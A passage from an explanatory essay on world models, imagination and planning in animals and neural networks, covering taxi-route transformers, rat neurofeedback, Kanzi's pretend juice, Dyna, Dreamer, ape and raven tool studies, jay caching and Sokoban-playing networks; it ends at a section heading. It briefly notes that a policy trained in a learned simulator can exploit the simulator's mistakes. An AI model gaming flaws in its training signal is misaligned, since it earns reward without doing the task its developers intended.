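Vafa and colleagues' new tests all examined the networks' outputs. A network could produce bad routes because its map was bad, or because it had a good map but tracked its position on it poorly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already addressed a related worry by restricting the test to destinations that did not require longer planning than the training rides, so that a failure to plan would not count as a fault in the map. It also found that adding layers to the network improved its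 performance far more than making each layer wider.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the original network trained on random walks. For each intersection, they averaged this activity over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a pattern characteristic of that intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, they could use these patterns to tell where the taxi was at least 90% of the time.

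They then tested whether the network uses the patterns. They chose scenes in which the taxi was one turn away from its destination. In each scene, they subtracted the pattern for the taxi's real position and added the pattern for another intersection, where a different turn would lead to the destination. The network chose the turn that was right for the false position in 93% of 200 scenes. It never chose that turn without the change, and chose it only 8% of the time when the researchers used the pattern of a random intersection.

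The network also holds information about the streets between intersections. When Beckmann and colleagues added the pattern for an intersection and then gave the network a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for 77% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93%. This meets the definition of a world model as information about which situation follows from which action.

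The routes implied a strange map because the network sometimes confuses one intersection with another. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in activity that has only 1,600 dimensions, so their patterns overlap. If the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the pattern of another intersection can become stronger, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal there but not at the true position. This happens mostly late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away. Such positions made up only 0.1% of those in training, but 5.4% of those in the test from which Vafa and colleagues drew their map.

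Beckmann and colleagues found a similar result in 146 pairs of rides that ended at the same intersection. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the network's internal activity correctly identified that intersection after both rides. The failures arose later, as the network followed the difficult continuations.

Lumping similar situations together turned out to be useful, because intersections that allow the same turns have similar patterns. When the network confuses two of them, it usually still chooses a legal turn, and it can then recover its true position from its record of earlier positions.

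Beckmann and colleagues tested their explanation, that position was represented too weakly, by strengthening the pattern for the correct position after every turn. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for pairs of rides, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Weak representation of position therefore explains a good part of the failures, but much remains unexplained.

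Their defence covers only the network trained on random walks. They could reliably identify the taxi's position for just 13% of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17% in the one trained with traffic. (The probe's 91% in the table comes from a different method and counts positions along rides, where busy intersections may dominate.) For these networks, Vafa and colleagues' verdict looks right. Training on shortest routes does little to make a network learn what lies off them, whereas random walks go everywhere, much as Tolman's unfed rats did.

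Even the better network does not seem to plan. Besides the network's map, Beckmann and colleagues found a pattern of activity that encodes the direction of the destination, which they call a goal compass. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. When they fixed it to north, the taxi headed north. The map makes legal turns more likely, the compass makes turns towards the goal more likely, and together they determine the next turn without the network comparing longer routes. A network can therefore use a model of its world at every step without planning. Planning would require the network to have internal plans, and its actions would have to change when a researcher changed those plans.

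## Imagining what is not present

Someone sitting in an office can work out whether the desks would fit better along the other wall, even if nobody is about to move them. Remembering the office as it was, or predicting what will happen there next, would not be enough to work this out. People differ in how vividly they picture such things, and nobody can measure vividness in a rat, so this section does not cover conscious imagery. In the functional sense used here, a system imagines if it activates a representation of something absent and uses it to choose, learn or answer.

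### Chains of covert responses

In 1651 Thomas Hobbes described a conversation about the English Civil War in which somebody suddenly asked what a Roman penny was worth. Hobbes thought he could see the connection. The war had brought to mind how the king was handed over to his enemies, which brought to mind how Christ was handed over, which brought to mind the thirty pence paid for it.

In *Why Private Events Are Associative* (2009), the psychologist Robert Epstein attributes such trains of thought to the fact that every response is also a stimulus. Opening the fridge reveals a cake, which makes eating more likely. Epstein calls this automatic chaining and argues that it continues when the responses are covert, meaning nobody else can observe them. Picturing the Eiffel Tower produces some of the neural activity that seeing it would, and the person then reacts to that activity. Suppes's rat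 also treated its last turn as part of the next stimulus, but its turns were visible.

The neuroscientist Germund Hesslow (2012), in *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*, proposes a more detailed mechanism, in which thinking is simulated interaction with the environment. The brain can prepare an action without carrying it out, and can activate its sensory areas without input from the senses. Learned links let a prepared action trigger the sensory activity that the real action would usually produce. This activity can then prompt another prepared action, and so on.

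An experiment by Tolman and Henry Gleitman from 1949 shows how this could guide a choice. They let rats explore a T-shaped maze with food in a dark box on the left and in a light box on the right. They then gave the rats electric shocks in a separate chamber that resembled the dark box. Back in the maze, the rats turned right, although both turns had always led to food. On the simulation account, this happens in four steps:

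1. At the junction, the rat prepares a left turn but does not yet make it.
2. The preparation calls up the sight of the dark box, which has always followed that turn.
3. The sight of the dark box now arouses fear, which stops the turn.
4. The rat prepares a right turn, which calls up the light box, and nothing stops it.

Studies of people support the parts of the theory that concern action and perception. People took about as long to imagine walking to a familiar place as to walk there blindfolded. Imagining a face activates a brain area that also responds to the sight of faces. Some patients with damage on one side of the brain fail to notice things on the opposite side of space. When researchers asked such patients to imagine standing on one side of a familiar square, the patients described only the buildings on their right. When they imagined standing on the opposite side, they described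 the buildings they had just left out. There is less direct evidence for the link from a prepared action to its expected result, though a robot has navigated a simple environment using only predicted input.

Dennett held that operant conditioning is too simple to explain how animals try out actions internally. Epstein uses covert chaining to reply that an animal limited to conditioning could still make covert responses and experience covert rewards and punishments. This seems right, but a covert trial is useful only if it calls up the consequence that would really follow. The animal therefore needs a world model, even if that model consists entirely of associative links. Links that run only from a situation to a response would not be enough. Simulation theory explains how associative learning could produce imagination, but it does not explain how imagination could work without a model.

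The theory has more trouble with combinations of things that the animal has never met together. A chain can join steps learned on different occasions, as when Epstein's pigeons joined three or four separately trained skills to solve a new problem. In the best-known case, from 1984, pigeons had learned to push a box towards a spot on the floor and, separately, to climb onto a box and peck a toy banana. When the banana hung out of reach and the box stood elsewhere, they pushed the box under the banana and climbed up. Turchin thought a dog could not do this with a bench unless trained to.

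Similarity between objects lets the theory explain a little more. A bronze bust is hard and heavy like a hammer, so some of what a person has learned about hammers may carry over to it, and the association is less arbitrary than Turchin supposed. But associations alone don't specify how the parts of an imagined scene fit together. The links between "dog", "bite" and "postman" are the same whether the dog bites the postman or the postman bites the dog. Epstein accepts that chaining may not explain all of thought. He also wrote that testing covert events would have to wait for better techniques. Some of these now exist for rats.

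### Rats that represent other places

A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires mainly when an animal is in a particular spot. A computer can estimate where a rat is from the activity of many of these cells. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish made these estimates many times a second while rats paused at a choice point in a maze. During some pauses the estimated position swept forward, first down one path and then down the other. It moved ahead of the rat more than behind it, so the activity probably represented possible routes rather than the one the rat had just taken.

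Other recordings show activity related to the coming choice. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, over a third of cells in one part of the hippocampus fired differently on left and right trips. A decoder using the activity of many cells could predict a rat's choice well above chance while the rat was still on the stretch that both routes share. In *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats*, about 64% of the cells active in the start box represented paths leading out to the food.

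Activity that predicts a choice may only reflect a decision the rat has already made. Sweeps down both paths are better evidence of imagination, since the rat can take only one of them. But similar fast sequences also occur during sleep, so a sweep doesn't show that the rat controls or uses it.

Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, tested whether rats could control their hippocampal activity by rewarding the activity itself. The rats first ran on a ball-shaped treadmill through a virtual arena to a tall marker, which moved after each visit. Using data from about 120 such runs, the researchers trained a network to estimate a rat's position from its hippocampal activity. They then disconnected the treadmill, and the display moved the rat to whatever location its hippocampal activity indicated.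 To reach the marker, the rat had to produce the activity associated with a location other than its current one.

Three of the four rats could do this. They took 15.1 seconds on average to reach the marker, compared with 6.9 seconds when running, though decoding and smoothing the signal accounted for a few of the extra seconds. The researchers calculated that the same paths would have taken much longer to reach markers shuffled between trials, so the activity was directed at the actual goals. In 10 of 161 trials, the rats reached the marker without moving their bodies.

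In another task, the rat stayed in the centre of the arena and used its hippocampal activity to steer an object to the marker and keep it there. The treadmill hardly moved during 38 periods of at least 8 seconds, with an average length of 17 seconds. In 34 of them, the rat was directing the object to the marker or holding it there.

Lai and colleagues chose each marker's location at random, so rewards can't have simply strengthened one fixed pattern of activity. However, the marker was visible, so the rats may have activated the representation of a place they could see as part of preparing to run there, much as simulation theory would predict.

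*Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback* describes an experiment without such cues. The researchers chose a location and rewarded rats when their hippocampal activity represented it. The rats learned to produce this activity, which usually jumped straight to the chosen location without representing the places in between. When the researchers changed the target, the rats changed their activity. Reward can therefore shape a covert response, as Epstein assumed, and that response can represent a place where the animal is not. But the rats used it only to obtain the reward, not to work out what they would find there.

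### Kanzi and the pretend juice

A system that imagines must keep what it imagines separate from what it perceives, or it will act on imagined things as if they were real, for example by trying to drink from an empty cup it imagines is full. Psychologists call a representation that is detached from reality in this way a secondary representation. Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, looked for secondary representations in a 43-year-old bonobo who had grown up among people and could communicate by pointing to symbols.

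Kanzi first learned to point to the container that held real juice, and he was right in all 18 training trials. In the main test, an experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two transparent, empty cups. She then pretended to pour the contents of one cup back into the jug and asked where the juice was. The right answer was the other cup. Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects* (2026) gives the counts:

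| Test | Kanzi's choices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pretend juice in one of two empty cups | 34 of 50 correct | 68% |
| Real juice or pretend juice | 14 of 18 for real juice | 78% |
| Pretend grape in one of two empty jars | 31 of 45 correct | 69% |

Someone who guessed would get at least 34 out of 50 less than 1% of the time. The choice between real and pretend juice controlled for the possibility that Kanzi thought there was real juice in the cups. If he had thought so, he should have chosen the two about equally often.

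The researchers also gave Kanzi no reward or feedback on the pretend trials, so he could not learn the right answers during the test. ScienceBlog's *The Bonobo Who Can Pretend* adds that he chose correctly on the first pretend trial with juice and on the first with grapes. If he had been drawn to whichever cup the experimenter handled last, he would have chosen the wrong one.

In Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?*, the biologist Daniel Povinelli suggests that Kanzi may merely have recognised that the researcher had left one cup alone. A rule such as "choose the cup that she did not handle last" would give the right answer in the main test, and the control with real juice does not rule it out. To test for such a rule, the experimenter could pretend to empty one cup, then lift the other and put it down again. The right answer would then be the cup she had handled last.

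Others accept that Kanzi followed the pretence but doubt that he was pretending. *Can apes play pretend?* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who would need to see Kanzi pretend to pour something himself to be convinced. The psychologist Paul Harris makes a similar point in Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, noting that two-year-old children routinely start such games. This objection matters less for the functional definition, which requires only that Kanzi represent the absent juice and use the representation to answer.

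Kanzi scored below 70% on the pretend trials. The animal cognition researcher Antonio Osuna Mascaró considers such scores normal for a test in which an animal is easily distracted. But Kanzi was right on about 99% of the rewarded trials mixed in with the pretend ones, so general inattention can't fully explain his errors. He may have paid less attention when there was no reward, or he may have found pretence hard. His training with symbols could also have strengthened or even created his ability to follow pretence, and an experiment on one bonobo cannot show whether it did.

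### Learning from simulated trips

In machines, researchers can build the imagination in and see what it adds. Sutton proposed the simplest version, called Dyna, in 1990. It adds a model to an ordinary value-learning rule:

1. The learner takes a real step and updates its stored value by the usual rule.
2. It records in a model what followed, for example that the left door led to the left arm and brought no reward.
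3. It picks a situation and an action from the model, looks up the result, and updates the value by the same rule, as if the step had really happened.
4. It repeats the third step many times before it takes another real one.

The maze with two arms shows the effect. There, the learner with cached values still went left after seeing that the experimenter had swapped the portions of food. Suppose that it also has a model, records the new portions there, and rehearses before it chooses. With α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, its values change as follows:

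| Simulated trips through each door | Left arm | Right arm | Left door | Right door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.788 | 0.563 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.938 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 0.531 | 0.969 | 0.591 | 0.759 |

On the second trip, the left door's value becomes 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.75 − 0.9), or about 0.788. After four simulated trips through each door, the learner prefers the right door. These eight simulated trips replace eight real ones, so the learner chooses correctly the first time it faces the doors again.

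This is imagination in the functional sense, because the learner represents being in the right arm while it is somewhere else and learns from that representation. Since the recorded steps can come from different occasions, Dyna could also learn Turchin's route from A to Z without ever travelling it.

Dyna also makes habit and planning harder to distinguish. The learner chooses by comparing only two cached values, but simulation has just changed those values. In 2014 Samuel Gershman, Arthur Markman and Ross Otto reported four experiments in which people's choices fitted a system like Dyna, where a model trains the habits, better than one where a model and habits compete for control.

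Sutton's simplest version can simulate only steps that it has recorded. The Dreamer series of agents replaces the record with a neural network, which can also predict the results of actions in situations it has never met. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduces Dreamer 4, which learns in three stages:

1. One network learns to compress video frames into short lists of numbers, and another learns to predict the next list from the earlier ones and the player's actions.
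2. The researchers add a policy and a reward model, which predicts how much reward a situation brings.
3. The policy practises inside the simulator, where training by reward improves it.

According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey with later updates, the simulator learned from 2,500 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, together with their keyboard and mouse actions. The policy first copied human players, then improved purely in simulation. Earlier Dreamer agents had also used real experience at this stage. The new simulator is slower to run but accurate enough for the agent to improve without it.

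Accuracy matters because errors build up. If each simulated step has a 1% chance of going wrong, only about 37% of 100-step sequences contain no error. A policy may also learn to exploit mistakes in the simulator, which earns no reward in the real game. The training method for Dreamer 4's simulator is therefore designed to keep errors from accumulating.

Dreamer imagines mainly during training. Once trained, its policy chooses an action from the current situation without first simulating the alternatives. The agent may still have learned things from imagined trials that it did not learn from real ones, much as a person can rehearse a speech and later give it without thinking ahead.

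### Holding a concept while writing about something else

The same survey points out that a language model's policy and world model are one network. There is no separate built-in simulator whose contents a researcher could read. One simple test is therefore to ask the model to think about something unrelated to the text it is writing, and then examine its internal activity.

The AI company Anthropic published such an experiment in 2025, which Lindsey (2026) describes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. In one case, the researchers asked the model to copy out a sentence about an old photograph while thinking about aquariums. They had already found a pattern of activity that stood for aquariums by comparing the model's activity when it was asked about them with its activity for other words. They then measured how strongly this pattern was present as the model wrote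 the sentence.

The pattern was stronger than for unrelated concepts, although the sentence had nothing to do with aquariums. The word "aquariums" in the instructions could explain some of this, because a transformer can draw on earlier text at every step. The researchers therefore also told the model not to think about aquariums. The pattern was still present but weaker, so the instruction to think about aquariums had an effect beyond mentioning the word. In Claude Opus 4.1, one of the most capable models tested, the pattern faded before the last layers, where the network determines the next word, so it could be present without appearing in the text.

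Other experiments in the same work tested whether models can report such activity. The researchers added the pattern for a concept directly to a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept only about 20% of the time. Anthropic calls the ability "highly unreliable and limited in scope". This low rate is stronger evidence against reliable introspection than against imagination, because a system could imagine something without being able to report it.

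In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used a method closer to the neurofeedback experiments on rats. They gave language models example sentences labelled according to the models' internal activity, then asked them to report or change that activity. The models could do both to a limited extent, and did better with more examples and with patterns of activity that had a clear meaning. They could monitor only a small part of their activity. Unlike the rats, the models learned from examples in their input, without changes to their weights.

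These experiments show that an instruction can make a language model represent something that its current text is not about. They are weaker evidence that the model uses the representation. The model could copy the sentence about the photograph equally well without representing aquariums, so removing that representation should not change the text. Better evidence would be a case where the model represents something absent, such as a rhyme word chosen in advance, and changing that representation changes the later text to match.

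## Planning in apes and ravens and its associative explanation

People often take a tool with them because they will need it later somewhere else. Two well-known studies tested whether apes and ravens do this too, and both concluded that the animals plan. In a later simulation, a learner that stores values and never considers the future made much the same choices as the animals.

### Apes that kept a tool overnight

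Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, described experiments on planning in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). According to Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*, they trained five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get fruit out of an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape handle four tools, only one of which was suitable. After five minutes they sent the ape to a waiting room and removed any tools it had left behind, according to Bräuer and Call's *Apes Produce Tools for Future Use* (2015). An hour later the ape could return to the apparatus, which was now open. To get the fruit, it had to choose the right tool, take it to the waiting room and bring it back.

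The apes did this more often than expected by chance. The best, an orangutan called Dokana, succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts. When the delay was 14 hours, she still succeeded more than half the time, and a bonobo called Kuno succeeded in 8 of 12 attempts. In a third experiment, the apes needed a hook to reach a bottle of juice. They again did better than chance, although they could not see the apparatus while they chose.

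Mulcahy and Call also wanted to rule out a simple link between tool and food. In a fourth experiment, they rewarded apes for bringing back the right tool, which the apes did not have to use. Two of the four apes never brought it, and the other two seldom did, according to Science News' *Mental Leap*. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the successful apes in the other experiments had saved the tool because they would need it.

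This control is weaker than it looks, because removing the need for the tool also removed the usual sequence of events. In the earlier experiments, food came as soon as the ape used the tool. In the fourth, the ape picked up the tool, waited, came back and received food for no obvious reason, so associative learning should also be poor.

Others objected that the apes may have taken the tool because they recognised it as useful, without anticipating its use an hour later. Bräuer and Call therefore gave 25 apes wooden boards, which were useless until an ape split them into sticks. Each stick could push one grape out of a tube and then stayed inside. The apes had eight minutes with the boards while the tubes were blocked, then 50 or 120 seconds to get the grapes. They prepared sticks mainly when they would need them, but averaged fewer than two per trial when eight would have been useful.

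That result answers the objection about useful objects. But the baited apparatus stood in front of the apes while they worked, and each arrangement of grapes appeared 15 times in a test period. The sight of grapes in the tubes could have become a cue for splitting the board.

### Ravens that chose a stone or a bottle cap

Jays may store food for the next day because evolution has adapted them to storing food, and such an adaptation need not extend to other behaviour. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Kabadayi and Osvath tested ravens on two tasks for which the birds have no known predisposition. In one, the ravens had to put a stone into an apparatus, which then released food. In the other, they had to give a person a token, a bottle cap, in exchange for food. Five hand-raised adult ravens took part, four in each task.

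The researchers first taught the ravens both tasks, with 35 training trials for the token, and let them learn that certain other objects were useless. Before the first test with the stone, each bird saw the baited apparatus but had no stone. The researchers took the apparatus away and, an hour later in a different place, offered a tray with the stone and three useless objects. They brought the apparatus back 15 minutes after the bird chose. The token test followed the same procedure, except that the bird chose from three trays in a row.

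Later tests lengthened the delay or added a small piece of food to the tray. The counts below come from adding up the individual birds' results:

| Test | Wait before use | Stone chosen | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful object or three useless ones | 15 minutes | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| The same, overnight | 17 hours | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| Small food reward also on the tray | 15 minutes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
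| Small food reward also on the tray | none | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

A bird choosing at random would take the useful object 25% of the time in the top two rows and 20% in the others. The ravens usually used what they had chosen. After the overnight wait, they got the food in 89% of trials with the stone and 96% with the token. One female figured out in her ninth trial how to open the apparatus without a stone, so the researchers left her out of the later stone tests.

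Kabadayi and Osvath gave two reasons for thinking that the ravens were planning. The birds chose the useful object on all eight of their first trials, before they could have learned anything from the delayed tests, and used it on six of them. They also chose it more often when they could use it at once. Kabadayi and Osvath argued that the length of the wait should not matter if the object had a fixed value.

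### How a stone becomes valuable

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, put simulated animals through both studies. He used the chaining model that he had proposed with Enquist and Ghirlanda in 2016. It stores two kinds of number:

- v, the value of making a particular response to a particular stimulus, such as taking the stone when it is on the tray;
- w, the value that a stimulus has acquired as a reward in its own right.

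Suppose that the animal meets a stimulus S, makes a response B, and then meets another stimulus S′. The model changes both numbers:

- v(S→B) increases by α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]
- w(S) increases by α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here α is again the learning rate, and u is the inborn value of a stimulus, which is high for food and zero for a stone. If the part in square brackets is negative, the number falls. The rule for w is the temporal-difference rule used for the maze, without the discount for later rewards. The learner chooses its responses as the simulated cat did, with β in place of 1/τ.

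The w values let value spread back along a chain of responses, as it did through the maze. Animal trainers use the same effect when they sound a clicker before giving food. After enough repetitions the click becomes rewarding, and the animal will learn new behaviour that earns only a click.

A raven's training with the stone is a chain of two steps. The bird takes the stone and arrives at the apparatus, then uses the stone and gets food. Lind set α at 0.2, β at 1, the value of the food at 6 and every v at 1 to begin with. If w starts at zero, and one ignores a small cost that he attached to each action, the values change as follows:

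| Training trials | v for taking the stone | w of the stone | w of the apparatus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 2.16 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 1.08 | 3.54 |
| 8 | 3.15 | 2.98 | 4.99 |

On the first trial, the apparatus has no value yet when the bird reaches it, so the value of taking the stone, v, falls. The food then raises the value of the apparatus to 1.2. On the second trial, taking the stone leads to an apparatus that now has value, so v begins to rise. The stone also gains value, even though the bird has never been fed just for holding it.

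Lind counted a minimum of eight training trials with the stone and assumed five unrewarded experiences with the useless objects. Those five experiences lower the value of taking each useless object to about 0.33. In its first test, this simulated raven would choose the stone over three useless objects about 85% of the time, without any information about what the stone is for or when the apparatus will return.

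Without the w values, food strengthens only the response just before it, which is using the stone. The value of taking the stone drops to 0.17 over the same eight trials, and the bird chooses it 22% of the time, slightly less often than chance. Lind also ran all his simulations without w, and they did not reproduce either study. Stimulus-response learning in the strict sense therefore cannot explain these results, and the associative explanation depends on stimuli that become rewards.

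### How closely the simulation matches the animals

Lind simulated 500 animals and used the same settings throughout. He copied the order of events in each study, including the training, the number of test choices and the delays. Each minute of delay was one step in which the simulated animals had only the background to respond to. He also rewarded them whenever the real animals could have earned a reward. Correct choices still earned food during the tests, so the animals could keep learning.

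The simulations followed the main trends in the real studies. Simulated apes improved over the two experiments with the first tool and did worse when the tool changed to a hook. Simulated ravens did better than simulated apes. Lind attributes this difference to training, because the ravens had more practice with the token and had already learned that the other objects were useless. The original comparison had suggested instead that ravens plan as well as apes, or even better.

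He also offers an explanation for the effect of the delay. In tests with a delay, the bird took the useful object once before the delay and again after it, so taking it could lead to food only every second time, rather than every time as in the tests without a delay. The tests without a delay also came last, when the ravens had had the most practice. The birds also walked past the apparatus or the experimenter on their way to the tray, which may have served as a reminder.

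The simulations match the animals' behaviour less closely in other places. Real ravens chose the stone more often than simulated ones did. The fit was worst in the fourth ape experiment, where the apes brought back the right tool only 2 times in 16, less often than in the simulation. Lind compared averages rather than attempting an exact statistical fit, because nobody knew the animals' starting values.

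The clearest mismatch between the simulation and the real birds is in self-control. In the simulation, ravens trained with the token almost never took the small food reward instead. Real ravens took it in 15 of 56 trials when they had to wait 15 minutes to use the token. Lind acknowledges that performance dropped more in the real birds, but he still counts their self-control among the results his model explains. The model explains why ravens usually passed up the small reward, but not why they took it in about a quarter of these trials.

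The simulation also leaves out part of what the apes did. Lind assumed the animals already had everyday skills such as holding objects and moving between rooms, and he modelled the choice of tool in detail but not the carrying. The apes had to take the tool to the waiting room, keep it for an hour or a night, and bring it back. The tool's acquired value might well explain this, since animals tend to hold on to valuable things, but the simulation does not test that.

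### Function and mechanism

The psychologist Robert Hampton objected that the ravens' choices reflect their training. Before the first test, food had repeatedly followed the use of the stone and the token, but never the use of the other objects. The ravens' success on their first trials therefore shows that they did not need to learn from the delayed tests, but they could still have been acting on habits formed in training.

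Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf had raised similar doubts in 2017. In *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*, Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) defended the study, saying that it compared function and did not infer a mechanism. They defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures that the animal cannot currently perceive, in areas where it has no predisposition. By this definition, anything that makes such decisions is a planner, whatever its internal mechanism.

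Lind accepts the definition and points out that his model satisfies it. He also says that the model cannot simulate different outcomes or reorganise information internally. It therefore does not plan in the sense defined earlier.

Comparing function is a reasonable aim, and the ravens did perform much like the apes. But Kabadayi and Osvath also made claims about mechanism in their 2017 paper. They wrote that decisions of this kind require mental representation of a distant event, and that the birds chose an item because of its relation to the future. Lind's model directly challenges these claims.

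The model shows that associative learning is enough to produce most of these data, but not that the animals used it, since a planner would also choose the stone. Lind therefore concludes that one cannot rule out an associative explanation. In its announcement, Stockholm University, where he works, made the much stronger claim that the study "rejects" human-like planning in ravens and apes.

A revaluation test like the one Adams and Dickinson gave rats could separate the two explanations. Once the ravens had come to dislike the food, a planner should lose interest in the stone at once, while Lind's learner, like any learner with cached values, would keep taking it. Lind recommends testing without reward, so that animals cannot learn during the test. A raven that passed could not be relying only on values like v and w, though it would not necessarily be a planner.

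### Acting for a need not yet felt

The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis holds that only humans can act for a need they do not currently feel. A cat waiting at a mouse hole is already hunting, so its patience is not evidence that it plans for future hunger. Thom and Clayton (2015), in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, explain why researchers treat the hypothesis as an important test. If an animal can imagine experiencing a future situation, the needs it would have in that situation should influence what it does now.

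In his 2025 review, Zentall counts the ape, raven and jay results as evidence against the hypothesis. The raven results are poor evidence against it because the ravens already wanted food when they chose. They took the small food reward every time the tray held neither a stone nor a token. Mulcahy and Call used juice in one experiment to reduce the influence of hunger, but an ape that is not hungry may still want juice.

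Caroline Raby and colleagues designed a more direct test for scrub jays in 2007. For six days, each bird spent alternate mornings in one of two compartments. In one it always got breakfast, and in the other it got nothing for the first two hours. The only food was powdered, so the birds could not store any. On the sixth evening they unexpectedly received whole food items and could store them in either compartment. According to *Time in mind*, the eight birds were not hungry at the time, but they stored an average of about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other (p = 0.02).

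In a second experiment, each compartment provided a different food for breakfast. The jays preferred to store each food in the compartment that had not provided it. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth commented in Science News' *Bird Plans* that the jays were the first animals to meet the criteria for planning "unambiguously".

The birds had only one chance to store food, so learning from the results of earlier storing cannot explain these findings. But Shettleworth also suggested a simpler explanation. Jays may tend to store a food where they have not previously found it, which spreads their supplies and limits what a thief can take. This tendency, known as compensatory caching, requires the birds to remember where food has been, but not to anticipate what they will find the next morning.

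This explanation cannot account for another group of experiments, in which jays ate their fill of one food and then stored the food they would want later. But those birds had several trials, so they could have repeated whatever had worked out well the first time. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* describes another objection from Suddendorf and Michael Corballis, who argued that the birds did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable.

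Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, devised a test in which planning and compensatory caching lead to different choices. Each Eurasian jay visited three compartments in rotation for nine days, and food was present every other day. For a bird that found food on the first day, the schedule was:

| Compartment | Days visited | Food on those days |
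|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 7 | yes, no, yes |
| B | 2, 5, 8 | no, yes, no |
| C | 3, 6, 9 | yes, no, yes |

If the pattern continued, the bird would be in A on day 10 and find no food there. A jay that plans for the next morning should therefore store food in A, whereas one that compensates for past shortages should store it in B, where it had found food only once.

In the experiment that used this schedule, the jays' behaviour was best explained by their storing food evenly. The researchers' comparison of models gave this explanation a probability of 72%, compared with 16% for compensatory caching and well under 1% for planning. A similar experiment with two kinds of food also favoured even storing.

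This is weak evidence against planning in Raby's jays and against compensatory caching. Only six birds completed the test, they belonged to a different species, and each visit lasted 15 minutes instead of two hours. They also had to combine a three-day cycle with a two-day one, whereas Raby's birds only had to learn that one compartment never provided breakfast.

Results from other species are mixed. Canada jays, unlike scrub jays, did not prefer to store food where they would get no breakfast, according to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*. In other tests of whether animals act for a future need, squirrel monkeys succeeded, while rats and rhesus macaques appeared to fail.

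Lind's simulation does not settle the question for jays either. He excluded birds that specialise in storing food, because their behaviour probably depends on inherited tendencies and because his model has no changing states such as hunger. He suggests adding hunger as an internal stimulus, so that an animal could learn responses to it as it does to a stone or a token. The simulated animal could then respond differently when hungry and when full. To explain Raby's result, though, the model would also need something that makes a jay store food in the empty compartment on the first occasion, which could be an inborn tendency to spread supplies.

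## Planning in networks trained on puzzles and chess

Researchers can look for a plan inside a neural network, change it, and see whether the behaviour changes to match, whereas in experiments on ravens and jays they have to infer the plan from what the bird does. They have done this most thoroughly with networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once.

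These rules make many mistakes permanent. If the player pushes a box into a corner that isn't a target, the box is stuck and the level is lost. Other fatal pushes look like progress. Suppose one target lies at the entrance to a narrow corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the nearest box onto the first target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor, so the player can never reach the last box. Deciding whether a Sokoban level of any size has a solution is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the level.

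### A network that does better if it waits

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on Sokoban by reward alone. The reward was 1 for pushing a box onto a target, 10 for finishing the level, −1 for pushing a box off a target and −0.01 for every step. The network has no explicit world model or search program. Each layer keeps a set of numbers for every square of the grid and updates them mainly from the numbers at that square and its neighbours. The standard version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick, and the numbers carry over from one tick to the next.

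Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They reasoned that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and make good use of extra time. After a billion steps of training, their network solved 99% of new levels, while a network built to simulate future moves solved 84%. Their network also did nearly as well with seven boxes as with four, although it had trained only with four.

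The most suggestive result was that the network solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty when the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The extra steps would not help a stored table of responses, because the picture stays the same while the network stands still.

The network also learned to give itself more time to compute. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and found that it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level. When the researchers made the network wait for six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they retrained it with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, it often stood still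 instead.

On levels that the network could solve only after waiting, its usual mistake without the wait was to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Waiting seems to prevent greedy pushes that seal a corridor. This shows that the network computes something useful over several steps, but it could be refining a plan or improving some other judgement about the position.

### Reading the plan square by square

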